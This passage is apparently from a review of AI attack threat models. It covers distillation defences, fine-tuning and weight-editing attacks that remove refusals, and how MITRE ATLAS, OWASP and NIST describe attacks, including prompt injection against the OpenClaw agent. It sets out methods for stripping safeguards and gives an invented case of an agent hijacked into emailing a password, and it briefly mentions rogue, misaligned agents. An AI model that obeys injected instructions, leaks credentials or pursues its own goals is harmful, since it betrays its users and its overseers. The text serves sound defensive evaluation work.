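
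FAR.AI's main worry is that an attacker can choose among models. If several are good enough for the purpose, the attacker only has to pay for the one that is cheapest to attack. A developer that raises the cost of attacking its model from $300 to $14,000 has protected that model, but an attacker who can get the same help from Grok 4.5 still pays about $58.

### A defence that passes or fails with the budget

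One study deliberately varied the attacker's budget for a different kind of attack, *distillation*, in which someone trains a small model (the student) on the answers of a stronger one (the teacher). Companies that sell access to their models object to this because a competitor can cheaply copy abilities that were expensive to develop. One defence, antidistillation sampling, changes the teacher's choice of words so that its answers stay mostly useful to customers but make worse training material. In the original tests, it cut the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by about 20%.

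*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) describes the attacker by three things. The *query budget* is the total number of requests to the teacher, and the *data budget* is the number of different questions the attacker has. The *interface profile* lists what the provider lets customers send and see. Anything the attacker does on their own computers isn't counted, since the provider can't limit it.

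The original tests assumed an attacker who asks each of 5,231 school maths problems once and trains on the replies as received. Libon and colleagues kept the same problems and models but relaxed the other assumptions one at a time.

They first deleted repetitive passages from the teacher's replies, which recovered much of the student's lost accuracy without extra queries or knowledge of the defence. At the defence's stronger settings, training on the raw replies had left the student worse than no training. After the deletions, training helped at every setting they tested where the teacher remained reasonably useful.

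The researchers then raised the query budget, so that the attacker could ask again when the teacher got a problem wrong. At the three weakest settings, twice as many queries as problems almost fully restored the student's accuracy. The stronger settings required more queries. The defence also gives ordinary customers worse answers, so they have to ask again too. The researchers therefore argue that a test should allow the attacker at least as many repeats as a customer would need. With that budget, the student's accuracy recovered almost completely at the stronger settings as well.

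Finally, they used *prefill*, a feature some providers offer that lets a customer write the beginning of the model's reply. Starting every reply with the word "First" raised the student's accuracy by about five more percentage points. With prefill and a large enough query budget, the defence had almost no effect at any setting that left the teacher reasonably useful.

This is one defence, tested with small models on school maths, where answers are easy to check. Asking again helps less if the attacker can't tell which replies are wrong, as with an essay or a research plan. But these modest changes were enough to reverse the conclusion, even though Libon and colleagues weren't trying to find the strongest attack.

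An attacker's query budget depends on money, the provider's usage limits and monitoring, and the attacker's skill at avoiding both. OpenAI has alleged that the Chinese company DeepSeek sent requests through third parties to hide their origin. Libon and colleagues suggest setting the budget by the cost of the attacker's next-best option, such as training a comparable model from scratch. The interface depends on the provider and can change from one model to the next. DeepSeek offers prefill, while Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A provider that relied on this defence and later added prefill would have to test it again.

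## Attackers who can fine-tune or hold the weights

A provider can withdraw a feature such as prefill because customers run the model on the provider's computers. It can't withdraw anything from someone who has a copy of the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Changing those numbers, or the activations inside a running model, counts as tampering. The usual method is fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples. A little extra training may remove the model's refusals, so the attacker doesn't have to find an input that gets past them.

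### Three positions an attacker can be in

A customer of a fine-tuning service uploads examples, and the provider trains a private copy of its model on them. Someone who downloads an open-weight model such as Llama has the whole model on their own machine. Stealing the weights of a closed model gives an attacker the same access, but it is much harder than downloading an open one.

| | Fine-tuning customer | Downloader of open weights | Thief of closed weights |
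|---|---|---|---|
| Can change | The training data | Weights, activations, prompts, everything | The same as a downloader |
| Provider can still see | The uploaded data and every later request | Nothing after the download | Nothing after the theft, though it may notice the theft |
| Safeguards left | Data screening, filters, monitoring, bans, and any refusals that survive | Only those in the weights | Only those in the weights |

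Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that moderation, monitoring and access controls don't apply once the weights are open. The classifiers around a closed model are separate programs that aren't part of its weights, and an attacker who runs the model themselves doesn't need an account that the provider could ban. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, add that defences applied during or after fine-tuning are also unavailable, because they only work if the provider controls the training.

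An attacker who steals a model's weights can do everything that someone who downloads open weights can, and may have less work to do. A company that never meant to release a model may have relied on filters and done little to make the model's refusals hard to remove. It may also keep versions without refusal training, such as the version of Opus 4.6 that Zhu and colleagues tested, and an attacker who steals one of those has no refusal training to undo.

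*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes another kind of attacker, who publishes a tampered add-on for a model and waits for victims to install it.

### The tampering budget

Tampering has its own units of cost:

- *Examples*: the number of different texts the attacker trains on.
- *Training steps*: the number of times the training program updates the weights. Each step uses a batch of examples.
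- *Tokens*: the total amount of text processed, counting repeats.
- *Compute*: the processor time.
- *Settings tried*: the number of training set-ups the attacker runs before keeping the best one.
- *Harmful data*: whether the attacker already owns suitable examples or has to produce them.

A claim stated in steps alone is incomplete, because

$$\text{tokens} = \text{steps} \times \text{examples per batch} \times \text{tokens per example}$$

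A step on 64 examples covers four times as much text as a step on 16 examples of the same length. Total training also grows with the number of set-ups an attacker tries. Trying 40 set-ups for 1,000 steps each takes 40,000 steps, although the best run took only 1,000.

The altered model must also stay capable, or the attacker gains a model that agrees to everything and can help with nothing. Hossain and colleagues write this into the attacker's goal. Let θ be the original weights and θ′ the weights after tampering with one of the permitted set-ups. The attacker looks for

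$$\max_{\theta'} \ \text{harm}(\theta') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{capability}(\theta') \ge 0.9 \times \text{capability}(\theta)$$

They measure capability by accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad and difficult exam, and harm by the StrongREJECT grader, which scores replies from 0 to 1. When they dropped the limit and chose whichever set-up gave the highest harm score, one model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 59% to 18% accuracy. StrongREJECT scores how specific and convincing a harmful answer is, not whether it is correct, so a test without the limit would have counted this attack as a success despite the lost accuracy. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) addresses this problem by measuring accuracy, compliance and text quality separately after removing a model's safeguards.

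### Fine-tuning through a provider's service

In 2023, researchers found that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to undo the refusal training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. According to Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, the researchers trained the model on the examples five times through OpenAI's own service, for less than $0.20.

Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so a customer can do it by accident. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary tasks and then gave it harmful requests. It complied with 1.5% of them before fine-tuning, 14.5% after 20 passes over a set of maths problems, and 45% after 20 passes over a set of database queries.

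The provider runs the training, so it can try to preserve the model's refusals while the customer's data changes its other behaviour. A simple defence, SafeTune, mixes examples of safe behaviour into the customer's data. A more targeted one, DeepAlign, limits how much training can change the first few words of the model's replies, where refusals usually begin. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B complied with harmful requests after training on 100 harmful examples.

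| Passes over the data | No defence | SafeTune | DeepAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 95.5% | 25.4% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 97.6% | 36.3% | 10.8% |
| 20 | 100% | 64.7% | 26.4% |

A tester who stopped at five passes would think DeepAlign had nearly solved the problem. The provider could cap the number of passes, but honest customers often want more because the model gets better at their tasks. Zhang and colleagues propose a defence that removes the part of each update that would weaken refusals, and report that it preserves nearly all of the model's original safety. The defence would not stop an attacker who downloads the weights, because they can fine-tune the model without it.

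A provider can also screen the uploaded data, although Hossain and colleagues cite attacks that get past screening by hiding a small share of harmful examples among ordinary ones. Even if the attack works, the altered model still runs on the provider's servers, where filters can block its replies and staff can close the account. The percentages in the table are for a model without these protections, so they overstate what a customer of a well-monitored service would get.

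### The claim for TAR

For open weights, the safeguard has to be in the model and has to survive training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to build one by rehearsing the attack. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), runs roughly like this:

1. Train the model to do badly on a hazardous subject, such as biology related to weapons.
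2. Simulate an attacker who fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps.
3. Measure how well the attacked copy does on the hazardous subject, and adjust the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less.
4. Adjust them as well to preserve the model's other abilities, then return to step 2 with a new attack.

In symbols, the defender looks for weights θ that minimise

$$\lambda_1 \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{hazard}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_2 \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

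The first term is the average danger left after a simulated attack, the second is the damage to ordinary abilities, and the two λs set how much each counts.

Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker who has full access to the weights but only fine-tunes them, for about 500 steps by default. They exclude anyone who can spend a significant share of the model's original training cost, since that person could build their own model without safeguards.

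The test of hazardous knowledge was WMDP, a set of four-option questions on which guessing scores 25%. The model was Llama 3 8B, and the results after tampering are averages over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks. RMU is an earlier method for making a model forget specific knowledge.

| Subject | Original model | RMU after tampering | TAR before tampering | TAR after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
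| Chemical security | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

TAR reduced accuracy on general-knowledge questions by 10.6 percentage points on average. It protected refusals much less effectively. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR's resistance to parameter-efficient fine-tuning varied. This less compute-intensive method trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged.

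### How the re-evaluation reversed the result

The paper by Tamirisa and colleagues and the re-evaluation by Qi and colleagues at Princeton and Google both appeared at ICLR 2025. Qi and colleagues examined an earlier version of the claim, that TAR resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and had been tested against 28 attackers. They attacked the released models only by fine-tuning, as the original threat model required, and changed small details of the set-up.

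| What Qi and colleagues changed | Accuracy on hazardous biology questions |
|---|---|
| Nothing (three attacks, as first reported) | About 25% for two, about 45% for the other |
| Random seed (the number that sets a program's chance choices), best of five runs | Over 60% for all three |
| A standard training program in place of TAR's own | High more consistently |
| Smaller updates at the start of training | High in every run |
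| Only text that TAR was meant to let the model keep | Mostly recovered |
| No tampering, only a different question format (first TAR model) | Over 45% |

The reported results were within the range of the five runs, so the original experiment wasn't wrong. But an attacker with the weights can rerun the training, test each result in private and keep the best, which means a defence that fails in one run out of five won't stop them.

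Qi and colleagues examined the training to find out why some attacks had failed. The first few updates to a TAR model were enormous and seemed to wreck it. When the first updates were smaller, they avoided this damage and the knowledge came back. This resembles the gradient masking that Carlini and colleagues found in image classifiers, where a defence blocks the attack's method but leaves the weakness in place. Tamirisa and colleagues had worried about a similar problem and chose their measure of danger so that simulated attacks would fail throughout training, not only in the first steps. This worked in the simulations, but an attacker could still train in a way the simulations hadn't covered.

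The last two rows of the table suggest that the biology knowledge was never removed from the model, since training on permitted text shouldn't add hazardous knowledge and changing a question's format can't add any. A second TAR model no longer failed when the format changed, but it had become overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

Averaging had also hidden the best attack. Only two of the 28 attackers used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which largely broke the defence. If, for example, 26 attacks left accuracy at 25% and two restored it to 70%, the average would be 28%. The defence would appear to work, even though an attacker who picked the best method would get 70%.

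RepNoise, another defence, failed in much the same way. It had reportedly kept a model refusing over 90% of harmful questions after it was trained on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The original test had fed the data in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the data, the worst of five runs produced a model about as harmful as an undefended one at two of the three learning rates. Training on a hundred harmless examples also restored much of the behaviour RepNoise was supposed to have removed.

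The attacks on TAR ran for 1,000 steps, so they refute the claim that TAR withstands 5,000 steps. They don't refute the narrower claim in the current version of the TAR paper, which mentions only hundreds of steps. Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may make attacks harder in some cases, but they object that the evaluations made the safeguards look more durable than they were.

### Results from 2026

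Hossain and colleagues built a standard test from some of these lessons. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful without reducing its capability by more than a tenth. They ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models of up to about eight billion parameters, five of which had extra defences. Every model ended with a harm score above 0.74 out of 1. In a smaller trial, Llama 3 70B reached 0.93 after training on 64 harmful examples, so size alone didn't protect it.

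The released TAR model did somewhat better than the undefended Llama 3 8B, with a worst score 0.12 lower. But the defense had made the model less capable even before any attack. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model, mostly because it gave more wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues also tested some defences against a weakened attacker, who could train for at most 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful. On Qwen3-8B, a defence called Booster reduced this attacker's score from 0.56 to 0.07 after the researchers tuned it against this attacker. Against the full-strength attacker, no version of the two defences in this comparison kept the score below 0.82. A developer could truthfully publish either result, so readers need to know the attacker's budget to interpret it.

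Testing with a larger fine-tuning budget still covers only attackers who fine-tune. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested an attacker who edits the weights directly, without training, to suppress an internal signal linked to refusal. One target was SEAM, a defence that makes harmful fine-tuning ruin the model, so this attack doesn't trigger it. On one set of harmful requests, the attack's success rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 2% to 73% with SEAM and from 5% to 26% with TAR. TAR therefore did better than SEAM against an attack that it wasn't designed for.

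Those rates depend on how many versions of the edit the attacker tries. Kuo and colleagues made up to 96 and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. With one version chosen at random, success against SEAM was 4%, and with 20 it was 39%. Ten versions picked after a trial on other requests succeeded 70% of the time, nearly as often as all 96. Kuo and colleagues then included the edit in the model's defensive training, which lowered success by 10–20%.

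Developers can keep adding simulated attacks to training in this way, and some are increasing the scale of those attacks, as in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). But Li and colleagues found that defences built for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stopped attacks at another. They also found that some older weight-editing attacks were much less effective on newer open models.

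### Removing the knowledge before training

The defences described so far start with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tried to stop the model from learning it. The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove documents related to hazardous biology. The strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, or 8–9% of all documents. Filtering didn't seem to harm unrelated abilities.

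O'Brien and colleagues tested an attacker who already had a good collection of harmful data, the 24,453 documents behind the biology part of WMDP. They fine-tuned the filtered models on it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, which took 17 hours on two high-end processors. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with defences added after training. Training on unrelated text didn't bring the filtered knowledge back, although it quickly undid Circuit Breakers, the defence that interrupts a model's processing of harmful material.

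An attacker could get around the filter by supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer before each question, the filtered models used it well. Adding Circuit Breakers blocked that attack, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. This failure may not be very serious, because someone who has the passage can read it without a model. However, the test questions were easy for anyone with the passage, and a more capable model might help a novice by combining many documents that the novice couldn't follow.

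Filtering also seems to work only for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues report that models trained on data without toxic text are not consistently harder to tamper with. They suspect that a model needs no precise facts to be rude or agree to a harmful request, whereas a laboratory method depends on details from relatively few documents. Their models were also much weaker than the leading open ones, so it is still unclear how well filtering works at larger scale.

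O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many. Anyone able to run 100 steps could run several thousand more at little extra cost. They think data may be the real obstacle, since WMDP's questions and documents cost over $200,000 to make and truly dangerous material could be harder to produce. If so, their test gave the attacker better data than a real attacker might have, but less compute. Data would be less of an obstacle if another model could write it, much as a teacher model supplies training data in a distillation attack.

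### What a durability claim can mean

An attacker who works offline has no account to lose and no deadline. They can repeat a failed run, wait for a better method, and try again years later on the same weights, which the developer can't update. With enough data and compute, they can teach the model whatever it lacks. No safeguard in the weights can therefore be permanent, and a claim of durability has to include a limit:

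$$\text{for every permitted change costing at most } B: \quad \text{harm}(\theta') \le h \ \text{ or } \ \text{capability}(\theta') < c$$

In words, an attacker within budget B gets either a model that is still safe or one that is no longer useful. The claim must also specify which changes the attacker may make. SEAM's claim covered fine-tuning, and the attack by Kuo and colleagues succeeded because it fell outside that claim.

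Qi and colleagues compare such a claim to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating means the safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. That delay helps protect a shop's safe because a guard or the police may arrive in time, but nobody will interrupt an attacker who has downloaded a model's weights.

Making safeguards harder to remove can still help. It stops people who lack the skill, money or data, and it may delay the rest. A defence that only withstands harmless fine-tuning is also useful, because it keeps ordinary developers from removing a safeguard by accident. Tamper resistance can benefit closed models too. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model that still can't do something dangerous after heavy tampering probably lacks the ability, so a jailbreak has little to bring out.

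The benefit of tamper-resistant safeguards can disappear quickly when people deliberately misuse open weights, because one skilled person can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for everyone else to use, much as one person can leak a jailbreak. A developer who claims that safeguards are durable should also compare the resources needed for tampering with those needed for the attacker's next-best option, such as using a comparable model with weaker safeguards, and should expect both to fall.

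## How MITRE ATLAS, the OWASP lists and the NIST taxonomy describe attackers

A company that wants to test a model has to describe the attacker before it can set a budget or a win condition, and it can start from three published sources. MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems. OWASP publishes ranked lists of the risks in applications built on language models. The US standards agency NIST publishes a taxonomy that sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. All three give security teams common names for attacks, but none is a complete threat model, and each leaves out different parts.

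### How ATLAS is built

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) follows the structure of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. A *tactic* is what the attacker is trying to achieve at one stage of an operation, such as stealing passwords. A *technique* is a way of achieving it, and some techniques have sub-techniques. An analyst describes a whole attack by listing the techniques in the order the attacker used them.

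Version 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics. Fourteen correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, including Reconnaissance (gathering information about the target), Persistence (keeping a foothold) and Exfiltration (getting stolen data out). The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, are not in ATT&CK.

AI Attack Staging covers the attacker's preparations, such as training a stand-in model, poisoning the target or writing inputs designed to fool it. MITRE notes that attackers can do some of this offline, which makes those steps hard to prevent.

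The dates in the file show that MITRE's attention has spread from models to the systems around them. MITRE added Privilege Escalation and Credential Access in October 2023, Command and Control in April 2024, and Lateral Movement, which means going from one compromised system to others, in October 2025. In describing Lateral Movement, MITRE mentions AI agents as valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than a standard user account.

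Much of the recent growth in ATLAS concerns agents. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project with companies such as Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase that added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. It lists the coverage of agents and language models among the project's main accomplishments. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, so a test plan that cites it should give the version.

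### Ways to reach the model

The ATLAS tactic AI Model Access most closely matches the access row of a threat model. MITRE describes routes ranging from full knowledge of a model's internals to access to the place its data comes from. The examples in the table are invented.

| Route | Example | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge of the model's internals | Someone with a copy of the weights | White-box |
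| A public programming interface | A developer who pays for each request | Black-box, or grey-box if the interface returns token probabilities |
| A product or service that uses AI | A customer typing into a shop's chatbot | Black-box |
| The physical environment | Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign that a car's camera will see | None |

The list separates two attackers who would both be labelled "black-box". The developer queries the model directly, while the shop's customer can reach it only through the shop's instructions and filters and may not know which model the shop uses. The list also includes the person with the sticker, who never queries the model.

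MITRE adds that an attacker may use different levels of access at different points in one attack. Describing access this way is often more realistic than assigning the attacker a single level, since an attacker might develop an input with full access to an open model and then use it on a product through an ordinary account.

The description is less helpful for attackers in the middle of the range. It has no separate category for an attacker who can see the model's reasoning or tell which filter blocked a request. Such information can change the outcome of a test, as visible reasoning did in Kurakin and colleagues' experiments.

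### What the maturity labels measure

MITRE gives each technique one of three maturity labels. *Feasible* means the technique has worked in research, *Demonstrated* means someone has shown it on a realistic system, and *Realized* means attackers have used it in a real incident. Users can filter the catalogue by these labels to separate emerging threats from established ones.

The labels reflect the evidence that a technique has been of use to an attacker, not how difficult it is. Searching conference proceedings for papers by a target company's researchers is easy, but it is labeled only Feasible. Searching preprint repositories takes about the same effort and is labeled Demonstrated. Collecting public AI artifacts, such as models and datasets that resemble the target's, is labeled Realized. The labels also don't measure how often a technique works, so a Feasible technique might be more reliable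 than a Realized one.

### Mapping the OpenClaw attacks

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can act on its user's computer and accounts without continuous human oversight. MITRE (2026) investigated four attacks on it that security researchers reported between 25 January and 3 February.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed control interface | An OpenClaw control interface that its owner left open to the internet | Passwords for connected services, and full control inside the agent's container |
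| Poisoned add-on | A user who installs a malicious "skill" from a public registry | The ability to run any program on the user's system |
| Malicious link | One click | Control of the whole computer |
| Hidden instruction in a web page | An agent that reads the page | An agent that keeps taking orders from the attacker's server |

These attackers need very different things from the victim. One researcher found hundreds of control interfaces exposed on the public internet without having to trick anyone. The poisoned add-on depended on users trusting it, so the researchers exploited weaknesses in the registry's API to make it look trustworthy. It reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.

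MITRE broke the four attacks into techniques and drew them as one graph to find the techniques they shared. These were direct and indirect prompt injection, getting the agent to use its tools, and changing the agent's configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls them "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on. A defender who blocks one interrupts several attacks.

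The investigation produced seven new techniques and a table matching techniques to possible defences. Some of the defences follow directly from OpenClaw's design. For example, the agent stored text from web pages in the same memory as its user's commands, with no record of how far to trust each item, so MITRE recommends hardening the memory and separating the agent's components. MITRE could not yet suggest a defence for three of the techniques, including one of the most common, changing the agent's configuration.

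MITRE's claim to have found the most likely techniques is harder to support. MITRE uses maturity as a proxy for real-world likelihood and treats the most frequent techniques as the most likely vulnerabilities. But its evidence is only four attacks, all from security researchers, who look for flaws that are new and worth publishing. Criminals might prefer more familiar techniques. The graph is better evidence of how the attacks fit together than of how often anyone will try them.

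The mapping also leaves out how well the attacks worked. In the web-page case, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer got the agent to run a program without the user's approval and plant lasting instructions in its future system prompts. MITRE's report doesn't give the number of attempts or the share that succeeded.

### OWASP ranks risks

The latest edition of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is dated 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). Each entry explains a risk, gives attack scenarios and suggests defences.

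| Risk | Rank in 2026 | Rank in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 3 | 6 |
| Supply chain | 4 | 3 |
| Data and model poisoning | 5 | 4 |
| Unbounded consumption | 6 | 10 |
| Misinformation | 7 | 9 |
| Hidden context exposure | 8 | 7 (as system prompt leakage) |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 9 | 8 |
| Improper output handling | 10 | 5 |

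A risk in the OWASP lists is something that can go wrong with an application, and several of the entries need no attacker. Misinformation can come from a model's own errors. Sensitive information often leaks because users typed it into a model by accident. Excessive agency means an application gives the model more tools, permissions or independence than the job requires, so a mistaken output can do as much damage as a manipulated one. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, even prompt injection includes input from a legitimate user that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend.

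This is a sensible way to write advice for developers, because removing a delete permission that an agent doesn't need prevents the same loss whether an attacker, a careless employee or the model's own mistake would have caused the deletion. It is harder for testers to use, because a test for "excessive agency" could involve a hostile web page, a badly worded request or only a long run of ordinary work.

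Two entries do imply something about the attacker. OWASP tells developers to assume that outsiders can discover the hidden context, which includes the system prompt, descriptions of the model's tools and any policy text that users don't see. An SC Media article produced with OWASP adds that developers shouldn't store passwords in the hidden context or rely on it alone to enforce permissions. This assumption applies Kerckhoffs's principle to prompts and fills in part of the knowledge row.

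According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's commentary, the main change to the entry on unbounded consumption is its emphasis on unequal costs. An attacker can send a cheap request that makes a reasoning model do a lot of expensive work. A cap on the number of requests doesn't stop this, so OWASP recommends limits on tokens and spending as well. Those limits protect the victim's budget, but the entry doesn't specify how large a budget a tester should give the attacker.

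### Why prompt injection stays first

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, OWASP based three-quarters of the ranking on practitioners' votes and one-quarter on recorded incidents. ReversingLabs, another security company, reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Automated classifiers identified 6,639 of them as having enough detail to sort.

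Prompt injection came first in the vote, but it would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. A small calculation shows how the weighting can produce this result. Suppose each risk gets a score out of 100 from the vote and another from the incidents, combined as

$$\text{score} = 0.75 \times \text{vote} + 0.25 \times \text{incidents}$$

In an invented example, a risk with 95 from the vote and 10 from the incidents scores 73.75, while a risk with 70 and 80 scores 72.5. A risk with strong support from practitioners can therefore stay at the top with almost no incidents behind it.

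OWASP attributes the low count to security teams' heavy effort to defend against prompt injection, which means fewer clean examples reach a public database. By this explanation, the count understates the risk. That may be true, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried prompt injection or if victims didn't notice it. Vulnerability databases also mostly record flaws in published software, so an attack on one company's private assistant might never appear in them.

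Tests give better support for the high rank. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past nearly every defence they tested, including several designed to stop injected instructions. This is evidence that the attack works when a skilled person attempts it, but not that many people do. It also counts against Invicti's conclusion that few incidents mean the defences are working. If defences are keeping the number of incidents down, limits on what a fooled model can do may contribute more than the model's resistance. OWASP advises assuming that someone will eventually fool the model and building the system so that nothing important breaks when they do.

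Misinformation had the largest gap between its rank in the practitioner vote, near the bottom, and its rank in the incident record, near the top. Because the vote carried three-quarters of the weight, misinformation rose only from ninth to seventh. Invicti suggests that practitioners still picture a user who believes a wrong answer, whereas an agent may now act on one. If so, practitioners underrated a failure that needs no attacker, and a team that planned its tests from the ranking would probably spend too little time on it.

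### The list for agents

OWASP has a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* dates its first edition to 9 December 2025 and lists goal hijacking, tool misuse, privilege abuse, memory poisoning and rogue agents as examples of its risks. According to the 2026 edition of the LLM list, that list covers a model that is one component of an application, while the agentic list covers a model that acts, with tools, memory that lasts between sessions, and consequences elsewhere.

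Most of these names suggest an outsider who, for example, hijacks the agent's goal or poisons its memory. A rogue agent could be one that an outsider has corrupted, or one that pursues the wrong thing without any outside involvement. Since goal hijacking has its own entry, the rogue agents entry is the most natural place on either list for a misaligned model.

To test whether an outsider can corrupt an agent, a tester plays the outsider and tries to corrupt it. Testing whether an agent misbehaves without any outsider involves setting up a situation in which it might, without suggesting the misbehaviour to it.

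### NIST's classes of attack

The taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, is closest in form to the older research on classifiers. The authors, who come from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco and the AI safety institutes of the US and UK, classify an attack by five things:

- *System*: whether the AI is predictive, like a spam filter, or generative, like a chat model.
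- *Stage*: whether the attack happens while the model is being trained or after its release.
- *Goal*: the property of the system that the attacker wants to violate.
- *Capability*: what the attacker controls.
- *Knowledge*: what the attacker knows about the system.

For predictive AI, the attacker's possible goals are the three that Biggio and Roli used: availability, integrity and privacy violations. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add *misuse violations*, such as jailbreaks, in which someone gets around a developer's protections against harmful use of a model. The older scheme did not include this goal because systems like spam filters cannot give users dangerous help.

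The index of attacks also has a class for supply-chain attacks, alongside the four goals. This class describes a means of access rather than a goal, since someone who tampers with a model before its users receive it could have any of the four.

The NIST taxonomy lists six kinds of capability for attacks on predictive AI. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at test time or the source code, or may only be able to send queries. The sixth, *label limit*, is really a restriction, since the attacker can add training examples but can't choose their labels.

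A diagram connects each attack to the capabilities it requires. To plant a backdoor, for instance, an attacker usually needs control of both training and test data. They might add pictures of stop signs with a yellow sticker to the training set, labelled as speed-limit signs, and later put the same sticker on a real stop sign. An attack that wastes the system's energy and time needs only queries. A defender who can rule out a capability can use the diagram to rule out the attacks that depend on it.

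Vassilev and colleagues divide attacker knowledge into the usual three levels, but their definitions differ a little from those of language-model researchers. They define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. They also class adaptive attacks as white-box, describing them as cases in which the tester explicitly tracks what the attacker knows about the defences.

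The three grades of attacker knowledge don't suit language models well, because an attacker may have read a defence's paper and code, as in the MELON test, without having the model's weights. A tester using only these grades would have to call that attacker grey-box, the same label given to someone who knows the model's architecture but has never heard of the defence. The chapter on generative AI has headings for stages, goals and capabilities, but none for the attacker's knowledge.

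Vassilev and colleagues leave out attacks that resemble traditional hacking, including attacks on the platform that runs the AI, because other taxonomies already cover them. This would exclude much of what happened to OpenClaw. An intruder who finds an open control interface and copies the passwords from a settings file hasn't exploited anything specific to machine learning. MITRE includes such steps because it describes whole operations. A tester who worked only from the NIST taxonomy could conclude that an agent resists hidden instructions and miss that anyone on the internet can log in to it.

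### One hidden instruction, described three ways

In an invented case modelled on the OpenClaw attacks, a user asks an agent to compare some products, and the agent opens a web page where someone has hidden an instruction. The agent follows the instruction, saves it in its memory, reads a password from its own settings and emails the password to a stranger.

With the techniques in MITRE's OpenClaw table, an analyst could write the attack as five steps:

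1. *Initial Access*: the agent opens the page (Drive-by Compromise).
2. *Execution*: the agent follows the hidden instruction (LLM Prompt Injection, Indirect).
3. *Persistence*: the agent saves the instruction for later sessions (AI Agent Context Poisoning, Memory).
4. *Credential Access*: the agent reads the password (Credentials from AI Agent Configuration).
5. *Exfiltration*: the agent emails it (Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool).

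MITRE rates the last technique Realized and the others Demonstrated.

On the OWASP list, the same event involves at least three risks. The instruction is prompt injection, the lost password is sensitive information disclosure, and one agent's ability to read web pages, open its own settings and send email without asking anyone is excessive agency. On the agentic list, the event would involve goal hijacking, tool misuse and memory poisoning. The OWASP description is the most useful for deciding what to fix, since the developer can remove the agent's access to the settings or require approval for emails to strangers.

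The NIST taxonomy classifies hidden text that makes an agent steal a password as indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015), an attack on a generative system after release by someone who controls material the model reads. The taxonomy lists this attack under three attacker goals. Stealing a password is a privacy compromise, making the agent recommend a bad product is an integrity violation, and making it stop working is an availability violation. To classify the attack, the tester must therefore decide what the attacker wants, which neither the term "prompt injection" nor OWASP's ranking requires.

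The table shows how much of a threat model each description provides.

| Part | ATLAS | OWASP | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | The password | Sensitive information | The privacy of the user's data |
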